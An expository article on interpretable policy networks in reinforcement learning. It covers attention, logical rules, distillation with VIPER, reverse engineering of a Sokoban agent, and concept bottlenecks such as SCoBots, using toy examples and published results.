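# Interpretable policy networks built from relations, logic and attention

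## Policy networks, value networks and architectural bias

An interpretable policy network is a decision-making neural network whose structure lets a person read part of how it chooses. Such networks belong to reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward. Modern reinforcement learning often trains two networks. A policy network maps what the agent observes to a probability for each action it could take, and a value network estimates how much reward will follow from a situation or from an action taken in it. Both usually consist of long chains of arithmetic on numbers with no stated meaning, so neither shows why it rated one action above another.

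Interpretability matters most where mistakes have serious consequences. *A Survey on Interpretable Reinforcement Learning* (Glanois, Weng and colleagues, 2021) gives driving and medicine as cases where people need to inspect a learned policy before anyone deploys it. Researchers have tried to meet this need by replacing some of the network's unlabelled computation with parts a person can name: relations between objects, logical rules, a few attention weights, or a value split into labelled terms. In each design, the rest of the decision remains as opaque as before.

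### States, actions and returns

A toy problem with invented numbers helps explain the vocabulary. An agent is in cell 2 of a row of ten cells, with an enemy in cell 3, a key in cell 6 and a door in cell 9. The agent holds no key, and it can go left, go right or jump. A jump carries it over an enemy in the next cell to the right and otherwise leaves it where it is. It picks up the key by stepping on it. The agent must take the key to the door, which earns a reward of 1 and ends the episode. The enemy never moves, and touching it ends the episode with no reward.

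The state is everything that describes the situation at one moment. In the row, it consists of the four positions and whether the agent holds the key. At each time step the agent receives the state, picks an action according to its policy, and gets back a reward and the next state. Many agents receive only an observation, which is partial information about the state, but in the row the observation is the full state. The return is the sum of rewards from now on, with later rewards counting for less. Mnih, Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues (2016), in *Asynchronous Methods for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, write it as R_t = r_t + γr_{t+1} + γ²r_{t+2} + …, where the discount factor γ is above 0 and at most 1.

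With γ = 0.9, the best play from cell 2 is one jump and then five steps right. The reward comes with the sixth action, so the return is 0.9⁵, or about 0.59. Going left first wastes two moves and lowers the return to 0.9⁷, about 0.48. Going right leads into the enemy, so the return is 0.

The action value Q(s, a) is the expected return after taking action a in state s and following the policy from then on. The state value V(s) is the expected return from s when the policy chooses the first action too. Suppose a policy jumps with probability 0.7, goes left with probability 0.2 and goes right with probability 0.1, then plays perfectly from the second move on. Its state value is 0.7 × 0.59 + 0.2 × 0.48 + 0.1 × 0, or about 0.51. The advantage, A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s), is how much better an action is than the policy's average in that state. Jumping has an advantage of about +0.08, going left −0.03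 and going right −0.51.

### Training an actor and a critic together

Actor-critic methods use the advantage to train the policy network (the actor) and the value network (the critic) at the same time. In the version that Mnih and colleagues built, the agent acts for a few steps and records its rewards. It then adds the discounted rewards to the critic's estimate for the state it has reached, and subtracts the critic's estimate for the state it started from. The result estimates the advantage of the action it took. If the estimate is positive, the training step makes that action more probable in that state, and if it is negative, less probable. The actor's weights θ move in the direction ∇θ log π(a|s) · A(s, a), where π(a|s) is the probability the policy gives to action a in state s.

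The critic learns by regression, reducing the squared error between its prediction and a target. The target is either the return the agent collected or the sum of rewards over fewer steps plus the critic's own value estimate for the state reached after them.

The return alone would tell the actor which way to move, but subtracting the critic's estimate as a baseline can make its updates less noisy. Some states are good whatever the agent does, and without the subtraction every action taken there would look good. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) explains why the subtraction doesn't change the average update. In a fixed state the probabilities sum to 1, so the average of ∇θ log π(a|s) over the policy's actions is the gradient of 1, which is zero. Any quantity that depends only on the state multiplies that zero and drops out. A good baseline makes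 learning steadier, but a poor one may not.

Once training ends, the actor chooses actions alone and the critic can be discarded. A readable critic would therefore show what training was pushing the actor towards, but would not by itself explain why the actor took a particular action. In methods with no separate actor, such as Q-learning, a network is trained to estimate Q(s, a) and the agent takes the action with the highest estimate, so the value network directly determines what the agent does.

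Policy and value networks often share layers. Mnih and colleagues used one convolutional network with two outputs, a set of action probabilities and a single value, which shared all earlier layers. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, calls this common but cites arguments that separate networks can be better because the actor and critic need different features. Sharing also matters for readability because a constraint on the shared layers affects both outputs.

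### What a network assumes before it sees data

Many networks would usually fit the same experience equally well. An inductive bias is whatever makes a learning method prefer one of them independently of the data. *Relational inductive biases, deep learning, and graph networks* (Battaglia, Hamrick and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of fitting a straight line to points, which assumes in advance that the process behind them is a line plus noise. An architectural inductive bias is one that comes from how the network is built.

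The convolutional layer is the standard example of architectural bias. It applies the same small set of weights across the input, so each output depends on a small patch. This design assumes that nearby pixels are related and that a pattern means the same thing wherever it appears.

In a ten-cell row with the agent in cell 2, an enemy in cell 3 and a door in cell 9, a convolution three cells wide and centred on cell 2 covers cells 1 to 3. It can therefore detect "agent with an enemy on its right", and what it learns there applies anywhere in the row. A fully connected layer links every input to every output with its own weight. The agent and an enemy to its right can occupy nine different pairs of cells, and nothing in the layer's structure makes it treat them as the same situation. The convolution is less suited to relating the agent to the door, because no three-cell patch contains both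 cell 2 and cell 9. It takes a stack of four such layers before any single unit depends on both.

| Layer | What it treats as a unit | Which units it connects | What it assumes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fully connected | Single numbers | All with all | Very little |
| Convolutional | Pixels or grid cells | Neighbours | Nearby things belong together, anywhere in the image |
| Recurrent | Time steps | Each step with the one before | Order matters, and the same rule holds at every step |
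| Graph network | Nodes, such as objects | Whichever pairs the graph links | The listed relations matter, the order of listing does not |

The table follows the classification by Battaglia and colleagues, who also warn that a bias unsuited to the problem can make the result worse by imposing constraints that are too strong.

An inductive bias makes a network easier to interpret only when the parts it imposes are ones people already have words for, such as objects and the relations between them. Convolutional networks have a strong inductive bias but are known for being hard to interpret.

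### Attention

Most of the object-based designs rely on attention, which lets a network connect any two units, however far apart, with a strength that it recomputes for each input. Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017) designed the usual form for machine translation in *Attention Is All You Need*.

Each unit starts as a vector, a list of numbers that describes it. In the row the units could be the agent, the enemy, the key and the door; the general word for such a unit is entity. Three learned matrices turn each entity's vector into three new ones: a query, a key and a value. (This "key" has nothing to do with the one in cell 6, and this "value" nothing to do with expected return. The vocabulary is unlucky.) To update one entity, the network multiplies its query with every entity's key, number by number, and adds up the products. That dot product is a score for the pair. The softmax function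 turns the scores into positive weights that sum to 1, and the output is the sum of the value vectors, each multiplied by its weight. With all the queries, keys and values stacked as the rows of matrices Q, K and V, the whole operation is

softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

where d is the length of the query and key vectors.

Suppose d = 4 and the agent's query scores 4 against the enemy, 2 against the key and 0 against the door, leaving out the agent's score with itself. Dividing by √4 gives 2, 1 and 0. The softmax raises e to each of these and divides by the total, which gives attention weights of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Without the division by √4, the enemy's weight would be 0.87. Vaswani and colleagues divide because dot products tend to grow with the length of the vectors. If the components are independent with variance 1, the score has variance d. When scores are large, the softmax puts almost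 all the weight on one entity and the gradients become too small to learn from.

The 0.67 is the weight on the enemy's value vector in a weighted sum, which doesn't establish that the agent jumped because of the enemy. If that vector is close to zero, the enemy contributes almost nothing to the sum, and further layers process the sum before the network outputs an action. A person can read the weights, but not the value vectors or the later layers. There are also a lot of weights. Vaswani and colleagues ran eight sets of attention, or heads, in parallel, and with four entities a single layer of that kind produces 8 × 16 = 128 weights for one decision. They suggested that attention could yield more interpretable models as a side benefit.

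In self-attention, every entity supplies queries, keys and values, and the same learned matrices work for any number of entities. Wright and Horowitz (2019), in *Attentional Policies for Cross-Context Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, used self-attention for self-driving vehicles that merge from two lanes into one. An earlier controller for the same problem had to set a maximum number of vehicles and pad or cut the input to fit. Wright and Horowitz put a self-attention layer in both the policy network and the value network, so each vehicle weighted whichever others were present.

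### Facts, variables and rules

Logic offers a different way of writing down entities and relations, and one that people can read directly. First-order logic needs only a few parts here. A predicate names a property or a relation, such as enemy(x) or closeby(x, y). The letters are variables, placeholders for any object. Putting particular objects in their place gives a fact: closeby(agent, enemy1) is true in the starting position, and closeby(agent, door1) is false. A rule states that a conclusion follows when all its conditions hold:

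jump ← enemy(X), closeby(agent, X)

The arrow means "if" and the commas mean "and". Without the variable, each enemy and each pair of cells would need a separate rule, which is the same problem the fully connected layer had.

A second rule could send the agent towards the key:

right ← key(X), right_of(X, agent)

In the starting position the conditions of both rules hold, and the second rule leads straight into the enemy. A rule-based policy therefore needs a way to settle conflicts, such as a fixed order or a weight for each rule, and anyone interpreting the policy has to read that part too. Soft logic, in which truth values can lie anywhere between 0 and 1, lets a policy learn such weights by gradient descent. Battaglia and colleagues use the word "rule" more loosely, for any function from entities and relations to entities and relations, including one that a neural network has learned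 and nobody can write down.

### From logical descriptions to architecture

Logic came first in reinforcement learning. Relational reinforcement learning, which took shape around 2001, described states, actions and policies in a first-order language and combined trial-and-error learning with methods that learn logical descriptions from examples. Its test bed was the blocks world, a simulated table of stackable blocks whose behaviour the agent did not know beforehand. What the agent learned contained variables, so it could carry over to other goals and to larger problems. *Relational Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Zambaldi, Raposo et al., 2018) gives the predicate above(S, A, B), "block A is above block B in state S", as an example of the background knowledge a designer could supply. The language was the inductive bias, because the agent could find only policies that the predicates could express.

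Somebody had to choose the predicates, however, and the agent needed its input as facts instead of pixels. Zambaldi and colleagues wanted to keep the bias without the hand-written predicates. Their network treats small regions of an image as entities and uses self-attention to compute the interactions between every pair with one shared function, whatever the distance between them. They argue that distance can be ignored because a ball can be to the left of a square whether a centimetre or a kilometre separates them. In the same month, Battaglia and colleagues made the general case for this kind of bias and rejected the choice between engineering structure by hand and learning everything from data.

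In the older systems, a person named the relation unlocks(key, lock). The 2018 network loses this advantage because nobody writes the relation into it. If the network computes something similar, a researcher has to discover it afterwards by looking at the attention weights, and then name it.

### Readable models and explanations after the fact

That last step does not fit neatly into the distinction most of the literature draws between readable models and post-hoc explanations. A readable model has workings that a person can follow. A post-hoc explanation, such as a heat map over the input or a sentence in English, is computed for a finished network that was not designed to be read. Glanois and colleagues reserve "interpretability" for readable models and "explainability" for post-hoc explanations, though many papers use the words interchangeably.

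Distillation trains a simple model to imitate a finished network. Saulières (2026), in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, classifies it as a way to produce interpretable policies, and lists 34 works that build such an imitator against 54 that learn a readable policy directly. The imitator is readable, but unless it replaces the original network, it is only an account of that network's decisions.

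Such an account is faithful to the degree that it names what actually produced the decision. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish faithfulness from plausibility, which is how convincing people find the explanation. Suppose that in training the agent always started in cell 2 and the enemy was always in cell 3. The policy network could then learn "jump in cell 2" and ignore the enemy. A text generator added afterwards might report that the agent jumped because an enemy was next to it. That explanation would be plausible but false, since the agent would jump on the spot for ever if the enemy were moved to cell 7.

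Jacovi and Goldberg add a thought experiment to show why asking users does not establish faithfulness. An explanation system for a text classifier highlights random meaningful words when the classifier is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would make better decisions because they could judge from the highlights when to trust the output, but they would learn nothing about how the classifier works. Faithfulness therefore needs tests on the network itself, such as erasing what the explanation marks as important and checking whether the decision changes. They also hold that designs described by their makers as inherently interpretable need the same tests, and cite attention as a case where later work cast doubt on that description. They expect no explanation to be perfectly faithful, since an explanation is an approximation and leaves things out, so they want a graded measure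 for judging when a method is faithful enough to use.

*The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) describes a model as simulatable if a person could take the input and the model's parameters and, in reasonable time, step through every calculation behind the output. The two rules above easily meet this standard, provided they are given an order. A small network for the same task might have 41 input numbers (four kinds of item in each of ten cells, plus one number for whether the agent holds the key), 64 hidden units and three outputs, though these sizes are also invented. It would need 2,816 multiplications to choose a single move.

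However, a model's form does not settle whether a person can simulate it. Lipton points out that a deep decision tree or an unwieldy list of rules may be harder to follow than a compact neural network. He also notes that a tree can be enormous while the path for any one decision stays short, so a person might be able to simulate each decision without understanding the whole tree. The term "simulatability" also has a second current sense. In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026), it means how much an explanation helps a person, or a language model standing in for one, to predict a model's outputs. An explanation could do well on that measure without anyone working through the model's steps.

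The strict definition is close to useless for a whole reinforcement learning system, because the inputs, the reward and the policy would all have to be simple at once. Glanois and colleagues suggest applying it to one component at a time, and they allow for a system whose decision-making a person can simulate but whose inputs nobody can interpret. An example in the ten-cell row would be a policy of two short rules that uses an uninterpretable neural network to determine whether closeby(agent, enemy1) is true.

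## Deciding which part of the decision must be readable

Whether a partly readable policy is readable enough depends on who needs the explanation and what they will use it for. Glanois and colleagues sort the reasons for wanting a readable policy into ethical, legal, operational and usability concerns, and add that an end user, an engineer and a legislator may each want a completely different explanation. A designer has to be more specific than these categories, because each use requires the network to expose something different.

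### Five uses for an explanation

An engineer looking for a fault needs to know at least which inputs the policy used. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) describes a medical network that picked up the word "portable" in X-ray images, which identifies the equipment, not anything about the patient's body. A list of the inputs used would expose that fault. If a policy looks at the right objects but relates them wrongly, for example by jumping when the enemy is on its left, the engineer also needs to see the relations to find the fault.

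A safety property, such as "the agent never walks into an enemy", covers every state the agent could reach. Checking it therefore requires the policy's complete rules in exact form, and usually a model of how the environment responds to each action. If a neural network supplies the facts that the rules use, the proof holds only when those facts are right.

To edit a policy's behaviour, a person needs a part they can change without disturbing the rest. Rules and modules (sub-networks that each have their own role) both offer this. Attention weights are much less useful here because the network recomputes them for every input.

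Someone working next to a robot mostly wants to predict what it will do next. Short rules help if the person can apply them in time. Knowing the current subgoal may help more. If the subgoal is "fetch the key", the person can predict the agent's general direction for several moves, though not whether the next move is a step or a jump. Prediction also requires the least faithfulness to the network's computation, because an imitator that always picks the same action as the network predicts it perfectly, even if it computes that action differently.

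Justifying an action to a user means comparing it with the alternatives. A doctor might ask why a system recommends one dose of insulin instead of a smaller one. A rule can show only that its conditions were met. A value network that splits its estimate into named terms could show that the larger dose scored much better on avoiding high blood sugar and slightly worse on avoiding low blood sugar. The doctor would still have to judge whether those estimates were accurate.

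| Use | What the network must expose | Designs that expose it | What stays hidden |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Finding a fault | Inputs used, relations used | Attention bottleneck, relational network | How later layers turn these into an action |
| Checking a safety property | The complete rules | Logical rules, distilled tree | Whether the facts given to the rules are correct |
| Editing behaviour | Rules or modules that can change separately | Logical rules, named modules | What happens inside a module |
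| Predicting the next action | Short rules or the current subgoal | Short rule list, network wired from a task formula | How a module chooses each move towards the subgoal |
| Justifying one action | Value terms for that action and its alternatives | Value network split into terms | How the network estimated each term |

A single design rarely serves every row. Splitting the value into terms might satisfy the doctor, but it offers little help to someone who has to prove a safety property, because a neural network still computes each term.

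### Rudin's case against explaining opaque models

Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argues that people should use readable models for high-stakes decisions instead of explaining opaque ones afterwards. Such an explanation usually comes from a simpler model that imitates the opaque one. If the imitation were perfect, nobody would need the original, so it must differ from the original in some cases. If the two agree 90% of the time, a user can't tell whether a particular case is in the other 10%.

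Even close agreement between two models doesn't show that one is faithful to the other, because they can reach the same predictions from different inputs. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a proprietary score that US courts use to predict whether a person will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a simpler model to the scores, found that this model depended on race, and claimed that COMPAS did too. Rudin objects that race correlates with age and criminal history in the data, so the simpler model could use race to reproduce scores that COMPAS computed without it.

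Rudin calls it a myth that readable models must be less accurate than opaque ones, at least for structured data whose features already mean something. Many people accept opaque models because they believe this. COMPAS takes more than 130 inputs, yet on data from Broward County, Florida, three if-then rules about age, sex and past offences predicted rearrest about as well. In Rudin's work on predicting electrical failures in New York City, the algorithms differed in performance by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. She and her colleagues gained more by interpreting the results and correcting the data.

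She therefore suggests that, for certain high-stakes decisions, nobody should deploy an opaque model when a readable one performs equally well. She accepts that readable models take effort and domain expertise to build, that finding the best short list of rules is computationally hard, and that companies would lose the profits they make from keeping their models secret.

The argument is harder to apply to reinforcement learning. Most of Rudin's evidence concerns single predictions from named features, whereas an agent may start from pixels and its actions have delayed consequences. In *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021), Rudin and her co-authors wrote that they knew of no general method for deep reinforcement learning that was readable and performed well. They left open when a readable policy can perform as well as an opaque one, and Rudin's proposed rule applies only when it can.

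They also counted fitted trees, attention and split rewards as post-hoc explanations. This is correct for fitted trees but odd for split rewards, because the designer splits the reward before the agent starts learning (Milani, Topin and colleagues, 2022).

*In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring, 2025) argues, against critics such as Rudin, that an explanation can be useful without reproducing the model's reasoning. Human experts often give reasons that don't match how they reached a judgement, and people rely on those reasons anyway. Hatherley and colleagues cite an experiment in which radiologists identified lung lesions 4.7 percentage points more accurately when the AI system marked the influential parts of the image. The markings made them more likely to follow the system when it was right and to overrule it when it was wrong. But Hatherley and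 colleagues also report studies in which explanations made the human-AI team perform worse.

*In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (Oh, 2024) makes a similar case for science. A researcher can use an approximate explanation to form a hypothesis about the world, then test it by experiment. Oh acknowledges proofs that computing an explanation that is both readable and faithful is intractable for most non-trivial models.

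These replies are convincing for predicting and justifying actions, where people can measure the benefit without knowing how the network works. They are much weaker for checking a safety property, because a proof about an approximation doesn't cover the network that actually runs.

*Explainability Is in the Mind of the Beholder* (2021) points out that nobody can add a readable design to an existing system. Distillation and reverse engineering can be applied to a network already in use, since both start from a finished network.

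### Replacing the network with a tree

*Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama, 2018) introduced VIPER, an algorithm that trains a decision tree to imitate a finished policy. A decision tree selects an action through a branching series of tests on the inputs, such as "is the ball to the left of the paddle?"

VIPER works in rounds. In the first round, the network plays, and the algorithm fits a tree to the states the network visits and the actions it chooses. In each later round, the latest tree plays, so the data include the states that its mistakes lead to. The algorithm labels each state the tree visits with the action the network would have taken, adds these examples to the earlier ones and fits a new tree. At the end it keeps the best tree from all the rounds.

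VIPER weights each state by V(s) − min_a Q(s, a), the gap between the network's expected return and the return after the worst available action, whereas plain imitation treats every mistake as equally bad. For a network that plays the ten-cell row perfectly with γ = 0.9, the starting position has a weight of 0.59 − 0 = 0.59, because going right leads into the enemy. In cell 5 the agent is safely past the enemy, and its expected return is 0.73. Its worst action there is to step back, which lowers the return to 0.59, so the weight is only 0.14. If both states appear equally often in the recorded data, the tree trains on the starting position about four times as often as on cell 5.

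Bastani and colleagues tested VIPER on a simplified version of the video game Pong, in which a paddle must stop a ball from reaching the bottom of the screen. The resulting tree had 31 nodes and played perfectly in testing. They then wrote the tree and the game's physics as a logical formula and ran a solver to search for a way to lose. The solver found that when the ball started near the edge of the screen, the paddle oscillated and could miss. They found a region where the tree chose a clearly bad action, and added a test at the top of the tree that selects a safer one. They ran the solver again and proved that the controller never loses from the range of starting states they considered.

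Bastani and colleagues used one small tree to find a fault, edit the behaviour and check a safety property. But the original network did not lose in the case the solver found, so copying the network into a tree had introduced the fault. The proof applies only to the tree, and they could not tell whether the network could lose in some other situation.

Distillation is therefore the better choice when the tree can replace the network, the inputs already have names, and somebody needs a proof, but it is a poor choice if the network stays in use. Milani and colleagues also warn that an imitator learns only from the states in its examples and may perform poorly in new ones.

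Size can be a problem too. VIPER's tree for the Atari version of Pong had 769 nodes, and *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) shows that VIPER's trees do not achieve the best trade-off between size and performance. According to *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024), people cannot work through the deep trees that VIPER produces. Its method instead distils policies into Python programs that a person can edit. *Programmatically Interpretable Reinforcement Learning* (2018) had already represented policies as programs. The designer supplies a partial program, or sketch, and an algorithm searches for the version that earns the highest return. The 2018 experiments used only symbolic inputs, so, like VIPER's tree for Pong, they relied on someone first turning the screen into named quantities.

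### Reverse engineering an ordinary network

Reverse engineering means trying to work out what a network computes without changing it. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, reverse engineered an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets in an eight-by-eight grid. Planning helps because one bad push can make the puzzle unsolvable. The agent was a recurrent convolutional network with no explicit model of what its actions would do, and Bush and colleagues wanted to know whether it had learned to plan anyway.

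Bush and colleagues first guessed how the network might represent a plan. For every square, the agent might store the direction of its next step onto that square and the direction in which it will next push a box off it, or "never" if it won't do so again. For each of the two, they trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that predicts the direction from the 32 numbers that one layer of the network holds for that square. These probes did far better than probes trained on the raw puzzle, which suggests that the network had computed the information itself. When drawn as arrows on the board, the predictions mostly formed connected routes from boxes to targets. The predictions also became more accurate when they made the agent wait five steps before moving, which gave it more time to compute.

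A probe can detect information that the network never uses, so Bush and colleagues also altered the plan. The probe has 32 weights for each direction and 32 for "never", and adding one of these sets to the network's numbers for a square pushes them towards that answer. They built levels that the agent could solve by a short or a long route, and where it normally took the short one. They then added the "never" weights along the short route and the weights for a direction at the start of the long one.

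When the two routes were paths for the agent, the agent solved 90% to 99% of the levels by the long route, depending on which layer was altered. When the routes were for a box, it did so in 56% to 81% of the levels. Random changes of similar size succeeded in 28% to 34% of the levels for the agent's path and 4% to 32% for a box's path, with large variation between runs.

The evidence that the agent uses these plans is strong, but the relative importance of the two concepts is less clear. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024), an earlier study of the same type of agent, found that most probes predicted well, but only the probe for box directions had a strong effect on behaviour, while the one for the agent's own directions had a mild effect. The results may differ because the earlier study counted effects on actions at individual time steps, while Bush and colleagues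 counted whole levels built to offer two routes.

Reverse engineering is the better choice when the opaque network has to stay in use and the question is about that particular network. It doesn't reduce performance and can reveal a plan that no designer built in, but it can confirm only concepts that someone thought to test. Good concepts to test were unusually easy to guess in Sokoban because each layer of the network had the same eight-by-eight layout as the board. Success on 200 levels of each type also doesn't prove that the result holds in every possible state. Bush and colleagues found evidence of planning in another kind of network and in a small version of Pac-Man, but they leave open whether a generic agent would learn to plan in a generic environment.

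### How surveys classify the field

Surveys of explainable reinforcement learning do not agree on how to sort methods. Saulières, who reviewed more than 250 papers with a cutoff of 2024, sorts them by what they explain (the whole policy, one sequence of interactions or a single action) and how they explain it. Among policies that are readable from the start, the largest group is hierarchical policies, in which a high-level policy picks a subtask and a low-level policy carries it out. Saulières lists 20 such works, compared with 12 that use rules and 10 that use decision trees, but interpretability was a goal in only 12 of the 20. Half of the works that train a readable model to imitate a policy use decision trees.

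Milani and colleagues instead sort explanations by whether they concern the features behind an action, the agent's training and environment, or its long-term behaviour. In *A Survey on Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, Qing, Liu and colleagues (2022) object that these categories overlap, since a policy written as a program shows which features matter and also describes long-term behaviour. Their own categories are the agent's model, the reward, the state and the task.

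As a result, the same method can fall into very different categories. Saulières classes VIPER as an explanation of the whole policy, while Milani and colleagues put it with methods that explain single actions. Saulières treats split rewards as an explanation of a single action, but Milani and colleagues group them with explanations of training and the environment.

Glanois and colleagues offer the most practical division for network designers, separating readable inputs, readable models of the environment and its rewards, and readable decision-making. They start with the inputs because a person can hardly follow a decision without understanding what went into it.

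## Turning observations into objects and facts

An agent that receives only pixels must find the enemy on the screen and work out whether it is close before it can apply the rule jump ← enemy(X), closeby(agent, X). Both steps took almost no work in the ten-cell row, because the observation already listed the position of every item. An agent that plays an Atari game from the screen gets 33,600 coloured pixels per frame, and a mistake in either step can make a readable rule false.

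### Four sources of entities

The simplest option is to do without objects. A convolutional network reduces an image to a coarser grid, the feature map, in which each cell holds a vector that describes one patch of the image. Zambaldi and colleagues treated every cell as an entity for Box-World, a puzzle about keys and locked boxes. This requires no labels, and the whole network can learn from reward. But the cells don't correspond one-to-one with objects. A large object covers several cells, two small ones can share a cell, and many cells contain only background. If the network relates one cell to another, a person has to look at the image to guess which objects are involved.

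An object detector produces entities that already have names. People draw boxes around the objects in example images and label them, and the detector learns to output a class, a position and usually a confidence for each object in a new image. The designer needs these labelled images and has to accept some errors. Emunds, Blüml and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable Meta-Policies for Neural Decision Making*, cite methods that extract the moving figures in Atari games almost perfectly, but expect even the best detector to get some objects wrong.

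Slot learning is meant to find objects without labeled data. The network has a fixed number of vectors, called slots, which compete for parts of the image, and it learns by rebuilding the image from them. Giving each object its own slot is often an efficient way to rebuild the image, so the slots tend to represent separate objects, but this isn't guaranteed. The slots also have no names, so someone has to check what a slot usually contains before a rule can mention "enemy".

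In a simulation, researchers can read the objects from the program that draws them. *OCAtari* (2023) describes a software package that does this for Atari games. The console has only 128 bytes of working memory, and the package converts the relevant bytes into a list of objects with their categories and positions. It can also extract objects from the image, but then it processes each frame separately. Emunds and colleagues use JAXAtari, a newer reimplementation of the games, which provides similar lists. Both packages identify objects almost perfectly with very little computation, and much of the research on readable Atari agents depends on them.

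### From positions to probabilities

NUDGE, a system that learns policies as logical rules, turns a list of objects into facts with a function for each predicate, as Delfosse, Dhami and colleagues (2023) explain in *Interpretable and Explainable Logical Policies via Neurally Guided Symbolic Abstraction*. For closeby(obj1, obj2), the function takes the positions of the two objects and uses the distance between them to estimate the probability that they are close. In the paper's example, the state becomes four numbers: 0.8 that object 1 is the agent, 0.6 that object 2 is an enemy, 0.3 that the two are close, and 0 for the action "jump", which stays at zero until the system applies its rules.

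The logistic function is a simple classifier of this kind:

P(closeby(x, y)) = 1 / (1 + e^((d − c)/s))

Here d is the distance between the objects, c is the distance at which the probability is one half, and s controls how gradually the probability falls around that point. Suppose c = 1.5 cells and s = 0.5. In the starting position of the ten-cell row, the agent is in cell 2 and the enemy in cell 3, so d = 1 and the probability is 1/(1 + e⁻¹), or about 0.73. The probability is about 0.007 for the key in cell 6, which is four cells away, and practically zero for the door in cell 9.

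Suppose a detector is 90% confident that the object in cell 3 is an enemy. If the policy multiplies the conditions of a rule, one common choice in soft logic, the jump rule holds to a degree of 0.9 × 0.73, or about 0.66. If the enemy is one cell further away, closeby drops to 0.27 and the rule to 0.24. Because a small change in position produces a small change in the result, gradient descent can adjust c and s along with the rest of the policy. Jumping at a distance of two cells wastes a move in this game, so training would tend to lower closeby at that distance.

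However, training can't make a predicate represent information that its inputs leave out. The formula uses distance without direction, so it gives the same value for an enemy in cell 1 as for one in cell 3. The agent would jump on the spot because of an enemy behind it, whatever the values of c and s. To avoid this, the designer has to give the function a signed offset or add a second predicate for direction.

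### Concept bottlenecks and the Pong agent

A concept bottleneck makes a model base its decisions only on named quantities. In image classification, where the idea became popular, one network maps the image x to a list of concepts c, and a second maps c to the answer y, with no other path from x to y. These concepts usually describe properties of a single object, such as its colour, but an agent usually also needs to know how objects relate to each other.

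*Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues, 2024) therefore uses two bottlenecks in a row. Its agents, called SCoBots, first turn the recent frames into a list of objects with properties such as class, size, colour, and current and previous position. Fixed functions written by people then turn this list into relations, including speed and the distance between two objects along each axis. An action selector picks an action from these numbers. During training the selector is a small neural network, because networks are easier to train than trees. Afterwards, Delfosse and colleagues use VIPER to distil the network into a decision tree, which replaces it.

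A person can then follow the path through the tree for any decision. In the game Skiing, for instance, one agent steered right because its horizontal distance to the left flag was more than 15 pixels.

They trained agents on nine Atari games for 20 million frames each. SCoBots mostly scored about as well as ordinary convolutional agents or better, though these were a weak baseline. In Seaquest, a submarine game, SCoBots with human guidance averaged 2,411 points and the convolutional agents 837, while the human reference score was 20,182. In Boxing the guided version did worse, with 69 points to 90. Guidance meant that a person had removed concepts that seemed irrelevant and, in some games, added rewards. In Skiing, SCoBots beat the convolutional agents only with guidance; without it, they got the same poor score.

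In the Atari version of Pong, the paddles move up and down and the agent has an opponent. An unguided SCoBot played well, but its tree mostly compared the height of its own paddle with the height of the opponent's and largely ignored the ball. Delfosse and colleagues found that the game makes the opponent follow the ball with a short delay. In 100,000 frames of random play, the heights of the ball and the opponent's paddle had a correlation of 99.6%. The ball also flickers on the screen, so the opponent's paddle may have been the more reliable signal.

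To test this reading, they made the opponent invisible while it kept playing. Both the SCoBots and the convolutional agents fell to the level of random play, so the convolutional agents evidently depended on the same cue. Post-hoc heat maps of the convolutional agents had not revealed this dependence, because they highlighted the ball and both paddles, as one would expect from an agent that plays Pong properly.

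They corrected this simply by deleting the opponent from the list of objects, and the resulting agents played well whether or not the opponent was visible. These agents can't use the opponent's position, even to aim away from it, but they could still win with steep shots that the opponent struggles to reach. A similar correction to a convolutional network would be much harder, because no separate part of it represents the opponent.

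Named concepts also make it easy to write extra rewards, although not necessarily good ones. In Kangaroo, the player is supposed to climb to a captive joey, but punching monkeys on the bottom floor earns more points. SCoBots finished the level only after Delfosse and colleagues added a reward for progress towards the joey. In Skiing, their first extra reward, based on the distance to the flags, produced an agent that stopped between two flags and stayed there, so they had to add a reward for speed.

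The bottleneck makes the inputs to the decision readable, but the object extractor remains opaque if it is a neural network. The action selector after the bottleneck also affects how interpretable the agent is. When Delfosse and colleagues removed the relations and left only the object properties, scores dropped noticeably in one of nine games for agents with a neural action selector, and in six for agents with a tree. A neural selector can compute relations from the objects' positions, so the agent may rely on relations that nobody named, even though every input has a name.

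### When a symbol has the wrong meaning

In the Pong agent, every concept was accurate. The number labelled as the opponent's height did measure that height, and the agent's only fault was relying on it, which a reader could see in the tree. Faults are harder to spot when the agent also learns what its symbols mean, because a rule that looks sensible may contain a symbol with the wrong meaning.

Marconato, Morettin and colleagues (2026), in *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI*, call this a reasoning shortcut: a model follows its rules and gives correct answers, but attaches the wrong meaning to the symbols in the rules. Their main example is a car that must stop if there is a pedestrian or a red light. The model is trained only on whether stopping was right. It can learn a "red light" symbol that also responds to pedestrians, because the car must stop for both. The error goes unnoticed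 until the rules change. If a new rule lets the car proceed in an emergency when there are no pedestrians, a car that classifies a pedestrian as a red light will drive on.

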